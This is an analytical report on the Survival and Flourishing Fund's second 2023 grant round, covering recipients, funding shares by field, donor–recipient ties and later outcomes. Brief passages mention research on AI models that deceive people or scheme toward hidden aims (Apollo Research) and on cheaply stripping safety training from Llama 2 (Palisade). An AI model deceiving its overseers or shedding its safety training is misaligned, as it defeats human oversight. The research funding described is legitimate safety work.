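The round supported 118 organisations, projects and individuals. SFF recommended money for 34 of them through its own procedure, and Lightspeed recommended money for 95, with eleven on both lists. The twelve largest recipients below account for $10.15 million, almost half of the headline total. They are ranked by the amount each was to receive under the rules in SFF's table, including Lightspeed money, Speculation Grants and Tallinn's separate gift to MIT.

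| Recipient | S-Process recommendation ($) | Meant to be paid ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | 829,000 | 1,572,500 |
| MIT (Tegmark group) | 223,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | 893,000 | 909,154 |
| SERI MATS | 48,000 | 885,000 |
| Apollo Research | 605,331 | 882,500 |
| FAR AI | 404,000 | 876,577 |
| SecureDNA | 803,000 | 835,930 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 564,000 | 761,659 |
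| Orthogonal | 0 | 713,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 397,875 | 600,000 |
| Palisade Research | 164,000 | 565,627 |
| SecureBio | 548,000 | 548,000 |

The Center for AI Safety had the largest S-Process recommendation, but CLTR was to receive over $660,000 more. A top twelve based on the S-Process alone would include Timaeus, Lightcone Infrastructure, Rethink Priorities' AI governance team and Fønix instead of MIT, SERI MATS, Orthogonal and Palisade.

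The ranking also depends on whether related recipients that SFF lists separately are counted together. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund were to get a combined $1.51 million, nearly as much as CLTR. SERI MATS and MATS London were to get a combined $1.17 million, which would put MATS ahead of MIT.

### Shares by field

SFF doesn't sort its recipients by field, and it lists the purpose for nearly all of them only as general support. The estimates below cover the 34 recipients with an S-Process recommendation.

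| Field | S-Process ($) | Share | Meant to be paid ($) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | 2,970,875 | 32% | 3,929,145 | 29% |
| Technical research | 2,814,331 | 31% | 5,085,758 | 38% |
| Biosecurity | 1,815,000 | 20% | 1,847,930 | 14% |
| Field-building and regranting | 1,418,000 | 15% | 2,452,659 | 18% |
| Other | 144,000 | 2% | 144,000 | 1% |
| **Total** | **9,162,206** | | **13,459,492** | |

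Governance and technical research received about the same amount through the S-Process, but technical research is well ahead once the other money is included. The table counts the Center for AI Safety as technical. It does technical research, but many people know it better for the statement it published in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Moving it to governance would raise governance's share of the S-Process money to 42% and cut technical research's share to 21%.

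#### Technical research

Apollo Research started in 2023 and builds tests for whether AI models deceive people. Timaeus, another new group, studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, using a branch of mathematical statistics called singular learning theory. The organisers of a summit on that theory received a separate grant of $20,000.

Palisade Research, also new, studies how people could use AI systems to cause harm. In 2023 it showed how cheaply someone could remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model.

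FAR AI was better established. The Future of Life Institute describes it as taking on safety research that is too large for universities to lead or too unprofitable for companies. Its research included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

#### Governance and strategy

CLTR works with the British government and other institutions to prepare for extreme risks. The Future Society, which has staff in the United States and Europe, worked on the European Union's AI Act. The Oxford China Policy Lab works on rivalry between the United States and China, with a focus on AI and other new technologies.

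Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, which did policy research, received $402,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, also received a grant. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank in Washington, received $189,000. Many of the other recipients have their roots in the effective altruism movement, so this grant suggests the panel wasn't only backing groups from that movement.

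#### Field-building and regranting

The Long-Term Future Fund had the largest S-Process recommendation in this group. It regrants its money, mostly in small grants, so SFF's table doesn't show where its $761,659 ended up. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fund had recommended $13 million over the previous sixteen months and accepted 37% of applications. At that rate, the money from this round would cover just under a month of grants.

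MATS pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. PIBBSS, which received $186,000, brings in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences to work on AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $410,000, runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley.

#### Biosecurity

SecureDNA offers free software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of dangerous sequences. SecureBio's work includes detecting new pandemics early. Both received large recommendations from the panel and little or nothing from Lightspeed.

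Fønix is harder to classify because SFF's table lists only its name and a Swedish sponsoring charity. It appears to be a project to build shelters against biological weapons. Without its $378,000, biosecurity's share of the S-Process money would be 16%.

#### Outliers

Three recipients fit none of these fields. The Center for Election Science ($96,000) campaigns for approval voting, which SFF's Recommenders also use to choose their discussion topics. The Earth Law Center ($24,000) promotes legal rights for nature, and The Intrinsic Perspective ($24,000) is a newsletter about science and culture.

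SFF's list of past grants includes $437,000 for the Center for Election Science in 2022-H2 and $100,000 for the Earth Law Center in 2022-H1. Both got much less in 2023-H2.

### How FLI's grants differed

FLI made four grants, three to policy groups and one to AI Impacts. Together they account for just over half of the S-Process money for governance and strategy. Tallinn gave only 19% of his S-Process money to governance and strategy, compared with 37% to technical research.

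The two Funders seem to have divided the recipients between them, so Tallinn's small share of the policy grants doesn't mean he cared little about policy. FLI covered 93% of the amount recommended for CLTR, 97% of the amount for The Future Society and all but $1,000 of the amount for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Only AI Impacts had a roughly even split. In 2024, after FLI had left the main round, SFF recommended $1.083 million of Tallinn's money for CLTR and $219,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

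FLI had published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but none of its money in this round went to groups campaigning for a pause. Those groups received their grants through Lightspeed.

### The small Lightspeed grants

SFF's table has only a short title and an amount for 68 of Lightspeed's 95 recipients, with a note that Lightspeed would announce the purpose and receiving charity. These grants total $4.68 million, just under half of Lightspeed's money. Half of them are for $45,000 or less.

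Most of the grant titles consist of a surname and a subject, and by far the most common subjects are alignment and interpretability. Many of these grants probably paid one person to do research for some months, which was possible because Lightspeed accepted applications from individuals. Other grants funded translations, student groups, a podcast and a study of vegan nutrition. The largest grant, $404,200, was for litigation on AI safety.

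Lightspeed made three grants to campaigners for a pause or moratorium on AI development, totaling $138,900, or 1.4% of its money. SFF's panel recommended nothing for any of them, but it may not have rejected them, since there is no public record of whether they applied.

### Comparison with the first half of 2023

Money was far more concentrated in the first round of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that round includes a single recommendation of $3.247 million for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which was 16% of the money, and two for FAR AI totaling $3.09 million. Eight recommendations in that round were for more than $1 million, while the S-Process produced none that large in the second round.

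The average recipient got about $708,000 in the first round of 2023 and $269,000 in the second, which distributed less money among more recipients.

Six recipients appear in both rounds, and five of them had less the second time:

| Recipient | 2023-H1 ($) | 2023-H2, S-Process ($) |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 3,091,000 | 404,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,733,000 | 410,000 |
| PIBBSS | 460,000 | 186,000 |
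| Centre for the Governance of AI | 116,000 | 5,000 |
| Topos Institute | 69,000 | 4,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | 22,000 | 893,000 |

The falls don't necessarily mean that the second panel thought less of these groups, because an organisation that has just received $3 million has less use for the next dollar. The Center for AI Safety's recommendation rose fortyfold. Its statement on extinction risk, published between the two rounds, made the organisation much more prominent, which may have helped.

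Biosecurity was also new this round, and received up to a fifth of the S-Process money. No recipient in the first half of 2023 was recognisably a biosecurity group.

### Ties between givers and receivers

Several people who gave or organised the money had close links with the recipients. Tallinn was on the board of the Center for AI Safety in December 2023, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Jaan Tallinn* (2023). The Center received the panel's largest recommendation, and all of that money came from Tallinn.

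Tegmark, whose research group received the gift to MIT, has ties to both Funders. He chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Tallinn sits on its board, as FLI's *Our people* shows. FLI put no money into this grant. The much lower S-Process figure suggests that the Recommenders and Funders would have agreed on less through the usual procedure.

Lightcone ran Lightspeed but received no money from it. Its $410,000 came through SFF's panel, which, according to Habryka, shared no evaluators with Lightspeed. The Long-Term Future Fund's case is less clear-cut because Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for it and Habryka co-wrote the fund's 2023 report. The table doesn't show which Lightspeed evaluators supported that grant.

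Andrew Critch, who helped found both SFF and BERI, volunteers as BERI's president. Recommendations for BERI itself and its collaboration with one research group totaled $112,000. BERI was also the receiving charity for SERI MATS, MATS London and the Oxford China Policy Lab, so about $1.54 million in all was to pass through it, mostly for projects it sponsored rather than its own work. Critch also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which received Lightcone's grant and two smaller ones.

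A donor who gives to a charity he helps to govern is spending his own money on something he knows well, and such gifts are common. The conflict of interest is more worrying when someone allocates other people's money, or when a donor's known wishes influence supposedly independent assessors. The Recommenders presumably knew who was funding the round, but nobody outside the process can tell whether that affected their scores for the Center for AI Safety.

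The published safeguards mostly cover Recommenders, who in the 2021 round had to declare conflicts of interest and step aside. SFF's announcement has no similar rule for Funders, who may make any grant they like. It also doesn't list which Speculator approved each Speculation Grant, so outsiders can't check whether a recipient had links to the Speculator who approved its grant. This gap matters because Speculation Grants determined how much SERI MATS, Orthogonal and several others received.

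SFC now also asks a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on proposed grants, and considers them when deciding which grants to make. The panel cannot block a grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. SFC had earlier given Speculators and Recommenders the impression that the panel could veto grants, and SFC's chief executive took responsibility for the mistake.

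### What became of the recipients

Of the 34 recipients the S-Process supported, 21 appear again in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2024 to 2026, some under new names. Of the twelve with the largest recommendations, only Fønix and the Long-Term Future Fund have not reappeared. None of the three outliers has reappeared.

The later sums are not directly comparable with those of 2023 because SFF now has much more money to recommend. It expected its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had joined Tallinn as a Funder. The recipients also had other donors, so their growth is weak evidence of how well the 2023 panel chose.

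In June 2026 the **Center for AI Safety** appointed Devin Kim, formerly of the AI company xAI, as president and set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with national security agencies (Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026)). SFF's support for the Center and its Action Fund peaked in 2024 at about $5.07 million. Almost half of this came from SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. In 2026 SFF recommended $135,000 for the Center, plus a matching pledge of $357,000.

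**Apollo Research** is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It received a 2026 recommendation of $315,000 for work on governance and on scheming, which means an AI model secretly pursuing aims of its own. All but $9,000 came from Moskovitz.

Rethink Priorities' AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Rethink Priorities still received the institute's grants in 2025, but by 2026 the institute had its own legal entity. MATS, Timaeus and PIBBSS, which relied on sponsors in 2023, have also become independent. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, also receives money on behalf of other projects.

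**Lightcone Infrastructure** has regained Moskovitz as a major donor. In 2023, Good Ventures, the foundation he started with Cari Tuna, gave Lightcone an exit grant for much of its work. In SFF's 2026 round, Moskovitz's share of the recommendation for Lightcone was $3.01 million, for general support. Tallinn's share was $178,000 plus a matching pledge of $493,000.

**PauseAI** received $20,000, one of the three small Lightspeed grants to campaigners for an AI pause. In 2026 SFF recommended $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, about two-thirds of it from Tallinn, and $38,000 for the movement's German branch.
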